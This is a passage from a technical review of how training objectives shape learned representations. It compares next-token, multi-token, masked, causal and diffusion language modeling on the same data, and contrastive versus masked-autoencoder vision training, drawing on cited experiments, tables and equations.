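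Written reasoning also helps if it contains the right steps. If a model writes the path backward and then forward, each token is easy to predict. But the training text then includes a worked solution, so this too is new data. When Frydenlund asked only for the path's nodes in any order before the answer, models succeeded in some runs but did not discover the backward order. In another version, models had to list the first and last nodes of every path, which requires no choice between paths, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a path from shuffled edges, not planning, and that the puzzle is a poor stand-in for planning in general. I find this persuasive as a limit on what the puzzle shows, but it doesn't account for the gap between models trained on identical examples with different losses.

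Changing the loss does not always work either. In Frydenlund's 2024 experiments, models trained with random masking rates solved the shuffled puzzle in 91–100% of runs when one larger encoder processed the graph and the answer together. With separate encoders for the graph and the answer, the same masked loss failed in every run at the larger size and succeeded in at most 64% of runs at a smaller size. As with the reversal curse, whether a better objective helps depends partly on the architecture.

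### Open-ended tasks

Bachmann and Nagarajan speculated, but didn't test, that next-token training would also hamper story writing, where an author has to settle the resolution before writing the conflict. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler tasks that also require deciding a later part first. One inspiration was the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", whose author needs the punchline before the question.

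In the sibling task of Nagarajan and colleagues, a model learns a hidden family graph from examples and has to produce new triples of two children followed by their shared parent. The natural method is to pick the parent first. Under teacher forcing, though, the parent is easy to predict once both children are visible, so the model gets little training in choosing it in advance. It has to learn which children go together instead. With 10 parents of 100 children each, there are roughly 100,000 pairs of siblings but only 1,000 links between parent and child. The researchers therefore describe the problem as inefficient use of data rather than an impossibility, and expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows.

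The score was the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training set. For Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, adding the teacherless loss to next-token fine-tuning raised this score on all four tasks, and by nearly five times on the two that involve a hidden graph. Models trained only on next-token prediction lost points mostly by repeating training examples. Rearranging the tokens makes the star-graph task easier, but it would not help with three of these tasks, which have no privileged order.

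Teacherless training produced small or no gains on a transformer with 86 million weights. In a first test on news summaries, larger multi-token models produced slightly more varied summaries of the same quality, though the difference was not always noticeable on one of the two datasets.

### Multi-token prediction in ordinary pretraining

Multi-token prediction is now common in large models, including DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Its popularity is weak evidence that it improves learning, because the extra heads also make models faster by drafting several tokens, which the main model then checks together.

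*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) gives a better test. Teoh pretrained models of 167 million to 1.2 billion weights on the same 31.5 billion tokens, with and without heads for predicting three extra tokens. Teoh then removed the extra heads and fine-tuned copies of the largest models on code or math with the next-token loss alone.

| 1.2-billion-weight model | Next-token | Multi-token | Soft multi-token |
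|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| Code problems solved within 64 attempts (HumanEval) | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |

Standard multi-token training worsened perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, at every model size. At the three smaller sizes, it also slightly lowered the benchmark average. At 1.2 billion weights, it helped with code and had mixed effects on math. These differences are much smaller than those on star graphs, and some might reverse with another random seed. Multi-token training also used about 26% more computation per token, so the methods were compared on equal data but unequal compute.

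The last column shows a correction that Teoh derived from the gradient. Let $p$ be an extra head's prediction of a token, $q$ the model's ordinary next-token prediction of that same token once it has read the text in between, and $x$ the token that occurred, written as a vector with a single 1. The error that drives the extra head's training splits into two parts:

$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x)$$

The first part moves the early prediction toward the model's own better-informed one. The second part is mostly noise from random variation in which token came next, yet it made up about 80% of the extra gradient reaching the shared layers. Soft multi-token training removes this second part from both the shared layers and the extra heads. The extra heads then learn from the model's own predictions instead of directly from the text.

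*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) combines masking with multi-token prediction by training models to predict the same targets from both complete and partly masked earlier text. This method gave the highest average score on four of the five models tested, up to 2.46 points above standard multi-token training.

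## Masked and causal language models trained on the same text

Multi-token prediction adds targets but keeps the left-to-right order, which masked language modeling (MLM) drops. Two large studies compared MLM with causal language modeling (CLM) on identical text. They used ordinary language tasks rather than puzzles designed to defeat one of the objectives, so they give a better idea of how much the choice matters in practice.

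### Encoders and decoders of the same size

Weller and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes for their Ettin suite. For MLM, they hid 30% of the tokens for most of the run and 15% in the last phase. They trained the largest pair, with 1 billion weights each, on a third as much text as the others because they lacked the computing time for more.

The team tested classification by fine-tuning every model on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They tested generation without fine-tuning, by averaging scores on ten tasks, such as answering trivia questions and choosing the right ending for a passage.

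| Weights | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Generative average, encoder | Generative average, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

The 400-million-weight encoder beat the 1-billion-weight decoder on MNLI, and the 400-million-weight decoder beat the 1-billion-weight encoder on the generative tasks. Encoders also led by about 2 points at every size on retrieval, the task of finding the passage that answers a search query.

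The convergence form of the data-dominance claim predicts that such gaps shrink as models grow. The MNLI gap has no clear trend, but the generative gap grows with each increase in model size, from 1.3 points to 8.3. Some of that growth may come from how the team tested the encoders. An encoder has no built-in way to continue a text, so they put three placeholders after the prompt, had the encoder fill in the first one, and repeated this until the answer was complete. At 1 billion weights, the encoder was only 4 points behind on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, but 22 points behind on TriviaQA, where it has to write out a fact from memory.

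Encoders did better on a few of the generative tasks. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-weight encoder scored 35.6% and the decoder 33.6%, but at 1 billion weights the decoder led by 39.7% to 37.3%. Weller and colleagues also name SciQ, another set of science questions, as an exception, but one of their tables appears to swap the decoders' SciQ scores with those for a different task. If so, the 400-million-weight decoder leads on SciQ by 91.8% to 65.6%.

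### Which pronoun the models prefer

The Ettin encoders and decoders also differ in which pronouns they prefer when there is no right answer. Weller and colleagues tested this with sentences from WinoGender, a test of gender bias built around occupations. Half of the sentences had a stereotypically male pronoun and half a stereotypically female one. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did. Both favored male pronouns over female ones, decoders slightly more so, and the decoders' preference weakened steadily with model size.

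Since both models trained on the same text, Weller and colleagues attribute the encoder's more neutral pronoun choices to the MLM objective. But they also had to test the models differently. The encoder filled in a blank, whereas the decoder's choice was the version of the whole sentence to which it assigned the highest probability, and that probability also depends on every word after the pronoun. The result is good evidence that an audit of the dataset would not have predicted the models' pronouns, but weaker evidence that the loss caused the difference.

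### Learning speed on 100 billion tokens

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models, with a standard budget of 100 billion tokens, and fine-tuned them more than 15,000 times in total. They fine-tuned every model with a bidirectional mask, including those that had used a causal mask until then. The table shows average scores for the smallest and largest models, with 40% of tokens hidden during MLM.

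| Task | 210 million, MLM | 210 million, CLM | 1 billion, MLM | 1 billion, CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 84.9 | 82.8 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 49.4 | 39.3 | 70.3 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 | 72.8 | 80.0 | 78.7 |
| Labeling names | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

MLM usually did better, and its lead grew with model size on the first two tasks. On MNLI alone, the gap at 1 billion weights was 12.5 points, compared with 1.9 in Ettin. Shorter fine-tuning may explain much of the larger gap. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, less than a tenth of MNLI's training set, while Weller and colleagues tried up to four passes through the whole set. In those 1,000 steps, a CLM model had to learn both the task and how to use later words, which its mask had always blocked.

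CLM was ahead early in training. After 2,000 of the 42,000 steps, the 610-million-weight CLM model scored 47.8 on retrieval and the MLM model 30.6. By step 20,000, MLM had a slight lead.

Most of CLM's early advantage disappears when the models are compared after the same number of scored predictions instead of the same number of tokens. With 40% of tokens hidden, an MLM model needs 5,000 steps to make as many scored predictions as a CLM model makes in 2,000. At those points, MLM scored 72.5 to CLM's 73.6 on classification, 27.9 to 26.9 on finding answers, and 89.4 to 89.5 on labeling names. On retrieval, MLM led 54.5 to 47.8. The comparison is rough, partly because the learning rate was still rising during the first 2,000 steps, but it suggests that CLM led early mainly because it had made more scored predictions. Later in training, MLM models did better on most tasks despite having fewer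 scored predictions.

### Switching objectives midway

If CLM learns faster at first but MLM ends up ahead, training with CLM and then MLM might work best. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this without increasing the total number of steps. A model with 610 million weights trained for 10,000 steps of CLM and then 32,000 of MLM beat one trained only with MLM by 87.9 to 87.0 on classification, 93.1 to 92.2 on labeling names, and 67.8 to 62.8 on finding answers. Retrieval scores were about equal.

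The 5-point gain on finding answers is somewhat uncertain because each schedule had only one pretraining run. In the 1-billion-weight MLM models, hiding 20%, 30% and 40% of tokens gave scores of 68.4, 62.0 and 70.3 on the same task. The dip at 30% looks more like an unlucky run than an effect of the masking rate, and it is larger than the gain from switching. The gains on the other tasks are smaller but more consistent across training lengths.

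Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained the finished models for another 22,000 steps of MLM, about 52 billion tokens. The model that had started with CLM then scored 88.4 on classification, compared with 87.5 for the model trained only on MLM. The team concluded that adapting an existing decoder is the best way to get a strong encoder.

Weller and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They continued training each finished Ettin model on the other objective, using 50 billion tokens for all but the largest size.

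| 400-million-weight model | MNLI | Retrieval | Generative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Decoder, switched to masked training | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Decoder | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Encoder, switched to causal training | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 |

Switching the encoder to causal training closed most of the retrieval gap but none of the MNLI gap, and left the encoder 4 points behind the decoder at generation. The encoder also got worse at identifying whom a pronoun refers to, falling from 70.3% to 54.0% on the harder version of WinoGender. The decoder scored 55.3% on that test, and guessing would score about 50%.

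Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of text. They argue that with only 100 billion tokens, CLM benefits from scoring every token, but that this advantage fades over trillions. The studies also differ in the length of the added MLM phase, which was about a third of all training in Gisserot-Boukhlef's experiment and about 2% in Ettin. Ettin masked 15% of tokens in this phase, giving about 7.5 billion scored predictions, compared with about 21 billion in the other study.

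The losses also differed slightly. When Weller and colleagues switched decoders to masked training, they used masked next-token prediction. *BidirLM* (2026) defines this as predicting each masked token from the network's output one position earlier, where a decoder would normally predict it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned with a bidirectional attention mask, so their CLM models could gain from an MLM phase simply by adapting to that mask.

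The results are therefore compatible. A short switch may not undo 2 trillion tokens of training, even if starting with some CLM helps. Weller and colleagues saved a copy of each model every 8.5 billion tokens, so others could test this by switching the same decoder at several points and keeping the MLM share constant.

A model can also retain effects of an objective it no longer trains on. At all six sizes, an Ettin encoder switched to causal training still beat the original decoder on MNLI, although both ended with the same loss and mask. The comparison is not exact, because the switched encoder trained on extra text. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, avoided this problem by adapting existing encoders to biomedical text in two ways, using the same data and compute. One model trained on MLM throughout. The other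 trained on CLM with a causal mask, then returned to MLM for one-tenth as long as the CLM phase.

On eight French tasks, the detour raised the average score from 58.9 to 61.6 for a 150-million-weight encoder and from 63.0 to 64.2 for a 350-million-weight one. In English the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points, which Touchent and de la Clergerie think is because the English encoder had probably already trained on biomedical text. Repeating the evaluations doesn't rule out luck in pretraining, but the detour scored higher in all five comparisons.

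They then looked for the part of the network responsible. To compare two networks, they gave both the same texts and computed, for each network, a table of how similar its representations of every pair of texts were. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, the networks' similarity is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value is 1 when both networks arrange the texts in the same way. In the lowest eight of the 22 layers, the detour model differed from the MLM model 5 to 44 times as much as two MLM models with different random seeds differed from each other. Higher up, it differed about as much as the seeds did. Further MLM training did not remove the difference, even when it lasted as long as the detour.

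Freezing the lowest eight layers during the detour, so that CLM could not change them, reduced the French score from 61.6 to 59.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from the MLM-only model's score. Freezing the next seven layers instead left the score at 61.2. So the benefit depends on changes that CLM makes in the low layers. Those changes are not enough on their own, because copying the finished low layers into the MLM model made that model slightly worse.

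The detour's effect is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the data-dominance claim, because the two models had the same text, architecture, final objective and final mask, and differed only in that one had been trained with another objective earlier. The effect is small, though, and the smaller model's English gain shrank from 0.5 to 0.3 points when the training text grew from 10 to 50 billion tokens, and the convergence form of the claim predicts such a decrease.

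### Separating the loss from the attention mask

All of these comparisons change the attention mask together with the loss. Encoders might be better at classification because masked language modeling is a better training objective, or because they were trained from the start to use words on both sides. Next-token prediction needs a causal mask, so a useful test would combine a masked loss with a causal mask, which none of these comparisons does.

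*Enhancing next token prediction based pre-training for jet foundation models* (2025), a particle-physics study, trains models on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, to predict either hidden particles or the next particle in a sequence. To separate the objective from the architecture, the researchers added a version that predicts hidden particles under a causal mask. The same design would work for Ettin. If a decoder trained this way matched the encoder on MNLI, the loss would explain the gap. If it matched the ordinary decoder, the causal mask would explain it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* already shows that a model with a causal mask can succeed on reversed facts when its training context hides part of the fact.

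Other experiments hold the loss fixed and vary the mask. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 decoders with each kind of mask. The decoders had previously trained only on next-token prediction. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests that includes MNLI.

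| Model | Bidirectional mask, best setup | Causal mask, reading the last token | Causal mask, averaging all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 89.4 | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 90.9 | 90.4 | 87.5 |

Under a causal mask, the vectors for early words contain no information about later ones, so averaging all the vectors works badly. When the classifier uses only the last token's vector, which can draw on the whole text, the bidirectional mask adds just 0.5 to 0.8 points. So the mask used in fine-tuning seems to matter little if the classifier suits it. We can't infer from this what a bidirectional mask would contribute during pretraining, when the model has far longer to learn to use it.

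*PreDiff-LM* (2026) compares two attention masks under a masked diffusion loss. One lets all tokens attend to each other. The other keeps the prompt causal and lets only the text being generated attend in both directions. Both versions start from the same pretrained next-token model, so the comparison can show which mask makes better use of existing weights, but not which is better for training from scratch.

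### When unique text is scarce

The Ettin models and Gisserot-Boukhlef's models trained mostly on fresh text. The comparison changes when training has to repeat text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained next-token models and masked diffusion models with 1 billion weights on 96 billion tokens in total, but varied how many of those tokens were unique. The next-token model was ahead at first in every case. The diffusion model overtook it before the end of the run when there were about 1.5 billion unique tokens or fewer, but did not catch up within 96 billion tokens when there were more.

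A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. Diffusion models overtook next-token models earlier in training when the models were larger, and slightly later when the text was better. In the most extreme run, a diffusion model trained on 1 billion tokens repeated 480 times scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU exam questions, compared with 41% and 29% for next-token training. Diffusion also overtook next-token training in code models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 10 billion unique tokens repeated about 150 times.

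*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 200 smaller experiments with 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so its real advantage may be larger.

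To measure the value of repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula from earlier work. If a model makes $E$ passes through $U$ unique tokens, the result is as good as training on this much fresh text:

$$D' = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

The constant $R$ measures how slowly repeated text loses its value. Its fitted value was about 31 for next-token training and 494 for diffusion. Under the formula, 100 passes through 100 million tokens are equivalent to 3.1 billion fresh tokens for a next-token model and 9.1 billion for a diffusion model, out of a possible 10 billion.

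Diffusion pays for this with computation. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute at which it overtakes next-token training grows as

$$C_{\text{crit}} \propto U^{2.174}$$

so doubling the unique text raises the required compute about 4.5 times. If this relation held far beyond the small datasets behind it, 100,000 times as much text would need some 70 billion times as much compute. The crossover therefore matters most where text is truly scarce, as with small languages or clinical records, and much less for a general model trained on the web.

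These experiments give mixed support to the convergence form. After one pass, the losses were far apart, at 7.07 for next-token training and 10.65 for diffusion, but their lowest losses were within 0.16 of each other. The next-token model then started to overfit, fitting its training text more closely while predicting new text less well, and further training on the same data widened the gap again. Diffusion models also overfit, as Ni and colleagues found in runs of up to 1,000 epochs, but much later.

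Ni and colleagues give three reasons for the diffusion models' advantage. These models learn to predict tokens in any order, they use more computation on each text, and masking produces many different training examples from each text. A text of $L$ tokens has $2^L$ possible patterns of hidden tokens but only $L$ left-to-right prefixes. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether order matters by training next-token models on rearranged copies of each text. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of the diffusion models.

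### The dropout explanation

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* that this benefit does not require the diffusion objective. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights on 3 billion unique tokens for 120 epochs and tried several ways to reduce overfitting in next-token models. One was token dropout, which hides random input tokens while the model still has to predict every next token. Another was ordinary dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. They also raised weight decay from its usual 0.1 to 0.5.

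| Training | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Next-token | 46.8% |
| Next-token with token dropout | 48.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
| Next-token with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token with 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Token dropout alone was enough for next-token training to match diffusion, and 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) put it 3 points ahead. If this holds generally, diffusion does better when text is scarce because random masking prevents overfitting, and dropout, a standard setting, can prevent it at least as well.

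Ni and colleagues hid 10% to 90% of a next-token model's input tokens in some runs and applied dropout at the same range of rates in others. Moderate amounts of either helped, but neither was enough to match diffusion. These gains conflict with Prabhudesai's experiments, in which neither hiding tokens nor applying dropout in the attention layers improved the next-token models' validation loss.

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gao and colleagues also found that dropout in the attention layers did little for benchmark scores, which is consistent with Prabhudesai's failure with it. Gao's token dropout picked a new share of tokens to hide for each text, from 0 to 100%, as diffusion training does, whereas each of Ni's runs used a fixed share. Gao and colleagues also had only a small advantage to explain, because diffusion led plain next-token training by little more than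 a point with 3 billion unique tokens. Ni and colleagues ran their tests on 1 billion tokens, where the advantage was larger. Gao and colleagues tuned dropout and weight decay only for the next-token models, so tuning might have improved their diffusion model too.

The answer affects how much the scarce-text results count against the data-dominance claim. Token dropout is partly a change of objective because it changes what the model can use to make its predictions, while weight decay and ordinary dropout leave the objective alone. If weight decay and ordinary dropout are enough to match diffusion, the same text still produces different models, but the cause is a training setting unrelated to what the model predicts.

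A decisive experiment would tune dropout and weight decay separately for each objective, at several amounts of unique text from 100 million to 10 billion tokens. It would train each model with several random seeds until its benchmark scores stopped improving, then compare those scores, because the two losses measure different things. A third group, tuned the same way but trained on next-token prediction in many orders, would show whether order matters once overfitting is controlled. If the tuned left-to-right models matched the diffusion models at every amount of text, Gao's explanation would be right. If the diffusion models kept their lead where text was scarcest, and the many-order models shared it, the advantage would come from what the models learn to predict.

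## Contrastive and reconstructive training on the same images

Masked and causal language models both predict tokens, so a network that exactly reproduced the distribution of its training text would minimize either loss. Contrastive and reconstructive training, the two main ways of training on unlabeled images, have no such common target. Contrastive training rewards a network for recognizing that two altered copies came from the same picture, while reconstructive training rewards it for filling in missing pixels. Networks can do best on these two tasks by keeping different information, no matter how many images they train on.

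### What each loss rewards

Contrastive training makes two views of each image, for example by cropping it in two places and shifting the colors. The network then has to pick out the matching view from a group of $N$ candidates. The standard loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{f(u, v)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(u, v_j)}\right]$$

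Here $u$ and $v$ are two views of one image, and $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are $v$ together with $N-1$ views of other images. The network computes the positive score $f$ from its representations of the two views. The loss is the cross-entropy for picking $v$ out of the $N$ options given $u$, so a network that scores all options equally has a loss of $\ln N$.

The best possible score is proportional to a ratio of probabilities:

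$$f^*(u, v) \propto \frac{p(v \mid u)}{p(v)}$$

The ratio measures how much more likely the second view is once the first is known. A random color shift, drawn independently for each view, is equally likely with or without the first view, so it cancels out of the ratio. The network therefore lowers its loss only by keeping information that the views share.

Minimizing InfoNCE also raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the views, a measure of how much one view reveals about the other. People often give this as the reason the method works. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version was more accurate but did not produce better representations. They conclude that the benefit comes from learning the probability ratios.

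A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstruction. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut each image into square patches and hid a random 75% of them. An encoder $E$ processes the visible patches, and a small decoder $D$ predicts the pixels of the hidden ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| D(E(x_{\text{visible}})) - x_{\text{hidden}} \big\|^2$$

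After training, the researchers discard the decoder and use only the encoder. Because the mean minimizes squared error, the ideal output is the average of all the completions that fit the visible patches. The encoder must therefore keep whatever helps predict the hidden pixels, and a feature matters more if it explains more of their variation. For example, lighting matters more than the shape of a bird's beak because it affects every pixel rather than only a few.

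### A weak signal and a strong nuisance

Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers, a signal with variance 1 and a nuisance with variance 9, and the representation can hold only one number. The signal might reflect which object is present, and the nuisance might reflect how bright the background is.

An ordinary autoencoder has to reconstruct both numbers. Its mean squared error is 1 if it keeps the nuisance and loses the signal, and 9 if it keeps the signal instead. No mixture of the two gives an error below 1, so the autoencoder keeps the nuisance.

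A contrastive network receives two views with the same signal but separately drawn nuisances. If it keeps only the nuisance, it can only pick the matching view by chance, which gives a loss of $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ with 256 candidates. If it keeps only the signal, the matching view has the same value, and the loss can approach zero. Keeping the sum of signal and nuisance is little better than chance, because the correlation between the two views' sums is only $1/(1+9) = 0.1$.

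The networks would still differ if each could store two numbers. The autoencoder would keep both and reduce its error to zero, while encoding the brightness would still not lower the contrastive network's loss. The contrastive objective favors whichever number the views share, whether or not it is useful, so if the views shared the brightness instead of the object, the network would keep the brightness.

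Real images somewhat resemble this example. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports that the directions in which images vary most account for most of the reconstruction error but are poor for recognizing objects, while low-variance directions remain informative. An autoencoder learns the high-variance directions first and the useful ones last, so its representations can keep improving long after its reconstructions look good.

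The autoencoder in the example sees the whole input, and masking can reverse the result. Suppose the image has three pixels, two that both show the signal and one that shows the nuisance. An ordinary autoencoder with room for one number still keeps the nuisance, because that leaves an error of 2, while keeping the signal would leave an error of 9. Masked training hides one pixel at a time. When the nuisance pixel is hidden, the error is 9 whatever the network keeps, because no other pixel helps predict it. When a signal pixel is hidden, the other one reveals its value, so the error is 0 if the network keeps the signal and 1 if it doesn't, and masked training therefore favors the signal.

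Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, prove a general version for linear autoencoders with one hidden unit. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the data, $r$ the direction that the network keeps, and $\rho$ the share of the input that is hidden. The part of the loss that rewards keeping $r$ is proportional to

$$r^\top \Sigma\, r \;\;\text{(unmasked)} \qquad\qquad \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top (\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r \;\;\text{(masked)}$$

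Masking removes each coordinate's own variance, the diagonal of the covariance matrix, because a hidden coordinate can't help predict itself. Only correlations between coordinates remain. In the paper's model of the data, all coordinates share one signal, and each has its own noise, which is stronger in some than in others. Under suitable conditions on the noise, the masked autoencoder finds the signal once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of coordinates, while the unmasked one fails however large that multiple is.

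This proves that networks trained with two different reconstruction losses can learn different features from the same dataset, and that more data does not necessarily remove the difference. But the proof assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. In a photograph, lighting and background color extend across many patches, so masked training still rewards a network for keeping them.

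The fraction of each image hidden during training also affects what a masked autoencoder learns. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* that the model recovers the information that the visible and hidden parts share. If the mask is too small, neighboring pixels are enough to fill the gap, and if it is too large, too little of the object remains visible. In their experiments, a linear probe on the representation classified 47.5% of images correctly after training with 10% of each image hidden, 67.4% with 75%, and 63.0% with 90%.

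### What vision transformers learned from ImageNet

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compares three vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. All three are "base" size and were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. One is a masked autoencoder. The other two, MoCo v3 and DINO, are joint-embedding models, which learn by matching the representations of different views of the same image. MoCo v3 uses a contrastive loss, while DINO trains one copy of the network to match another's output and doesn't need views of other images for comparison.

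The researchers measured similarity with CKA, as Touchent and de la Clergerie did for text models. MoCo v3 and DINO had very similar representations in most layers, and both differed greatly from the masked autoencoder's. The differences appeared early in the network and were largest in the attention and normalization layers. The objective affected the representations more than the architecture did. A convolutional network and a transformer both trained with joint embedding were more alike than two transformers, one trained with joint embedding and the other with reconstruction.

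Masked Siamese Networks hide patches, as a masked autoencoder does, but they learn by matching representations instead of reconstructing pixels. Their representations were much closer to those of DINO and MoCo v3 than to those of the masked autoencoder, so masking alone does not explain the difference.

Which objective looks better depends on the test. The table combines Shekhar's results with fine-tuning results from He and colleagues, whose masked autoencoder trained for twice as long as Shekhar's. Detection scores are average precision at locating objects in photographs, with the pretrained network either frozen or fine-tuned.

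| Model | Classification, linear probe | Classification, fine-tuned | Detection, frozen | Detection, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 67.7% | 83.6% | 30.3 | 51.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3% | 83.2% | 28.8 | 48.8 |
| DINO | 77.8% | 82.8% | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The masked autoencoder scores about 9 to 10 points below the contrastive models with a linear probe, but slightly above them after fine-tuning. Part of the reason is that some of its useful information is in earlier layers, which a standard linear probe doesn't use. Giving the probe access to every layer raised the masked autoencoder's score from 67.7% to 70.1%, but slightly lowered the scores of DINO and MoCo v3. Fine-tuning made the masked autoencoder's representations very similar to those of a pretrained MoCo v3.

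The linear probe is also sensitive to details unrelated to the loss. In a larger masked autoencoder, He and colleagues raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% by deepening the decoder from one block to eight, while fine-tuned accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%. With a shallow decoder, the last layers of the encoder must specialize in producing pixels. Fine-tuning just one block of the encoder raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. So a low linear-probe score does not mean the network failed to learn what distinguishes the classes.

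These gaps give some support to the convergence form of the data-dominance claim if the model will be fine-tuned, but less if its representations will be used as they are. Shekhar and colleagues also tested only one model size, so their results can't show whether the differences shrink with scale.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared attention in MoCo v3 and SimMIM, another method that reconstructs hidden patches, again on ImageNet. For each patch, they measured the average distance to the patches it drew information from. In the later layers, this distance was much greater in MoCo v3, whose attention maps traced the outlines of whole objects. These maps were almost the same for every patch, so the patches ended up with similar representations. In SimMIM, attention stayed local and varied by patch. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised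 Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives the same contrast mathematically, showing that masked reconstruction produces diverse attention patterns while contrastive training makes them collapse to global ones.

Park and colleagues also tested the networks on images with altered textures and images with noise added at different levels of detail. The contrastive network relied more on shape and was less affected by fine-grained noise, while the masked one relied more on texture. Training on a weighted sum of the two losses worked better than either loss alone, both on linear probes and after fine-tuning. The combined network resembled SimMIM in its early layers and MoCo v3 in its later ones.

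MoCo v3 and SimMIM both date from 2021, and later results complicate the contrast between shape and texture. Kong and colleagues found that a masked autoencoder's reliance on shape depended on how much of the image it had to fill in. It scored 0.14 with 10% of the image hidden, 0.26 with 75% and 0.20 with 90%, where higher scores mean more use of shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 transformers, including newer masked models and DINOv3, and found that many of them use shape cues. This is a reason not to treat texture bias as a fixed property of masked training, though it doesn't refute Park's comparison, because the 25 models differ in training data as well as in objective.

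### When joint embedding beats reconstruction

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out exactly what information each approach keeps when the network is linear. Their reconstruction loss is the squared error in recovering an image from an altered copy. Their joint-embedding loss is the squared distance between the representations of two altered copies, with a constraint that stops the network from giving every image the same representation.

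Suppose the images consist of uncorrelated components. Let $c$ be a component's variance in the data and $a$ the variance that random alteration, or augmentation, adds to it. In the solutions that Van Assel and colleagues derive, the network keeps the components with the highest scores, where the scores are

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c + a}} \;\;\text{for reconstruction} \qquad\qquad \frac{c}{c + a} \;\;\text{for joint embedding}$$

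The joint-embedding score depends only on how large the alteration is relative to the component. The reconstruction score also grows with the component's size. With room for one component, a network keeps the signal only if the signal's score is higher than the nuisance's:

| Component | $c$ | $a$ | Reconstruction score | Joint-embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
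| Strong nuisance, general augmentation | 9 | 1 | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Strong nuisance, targeted augmentation | 9 | 19 | 1.70 | 0.32 |
| Weak nuisance, little altered | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

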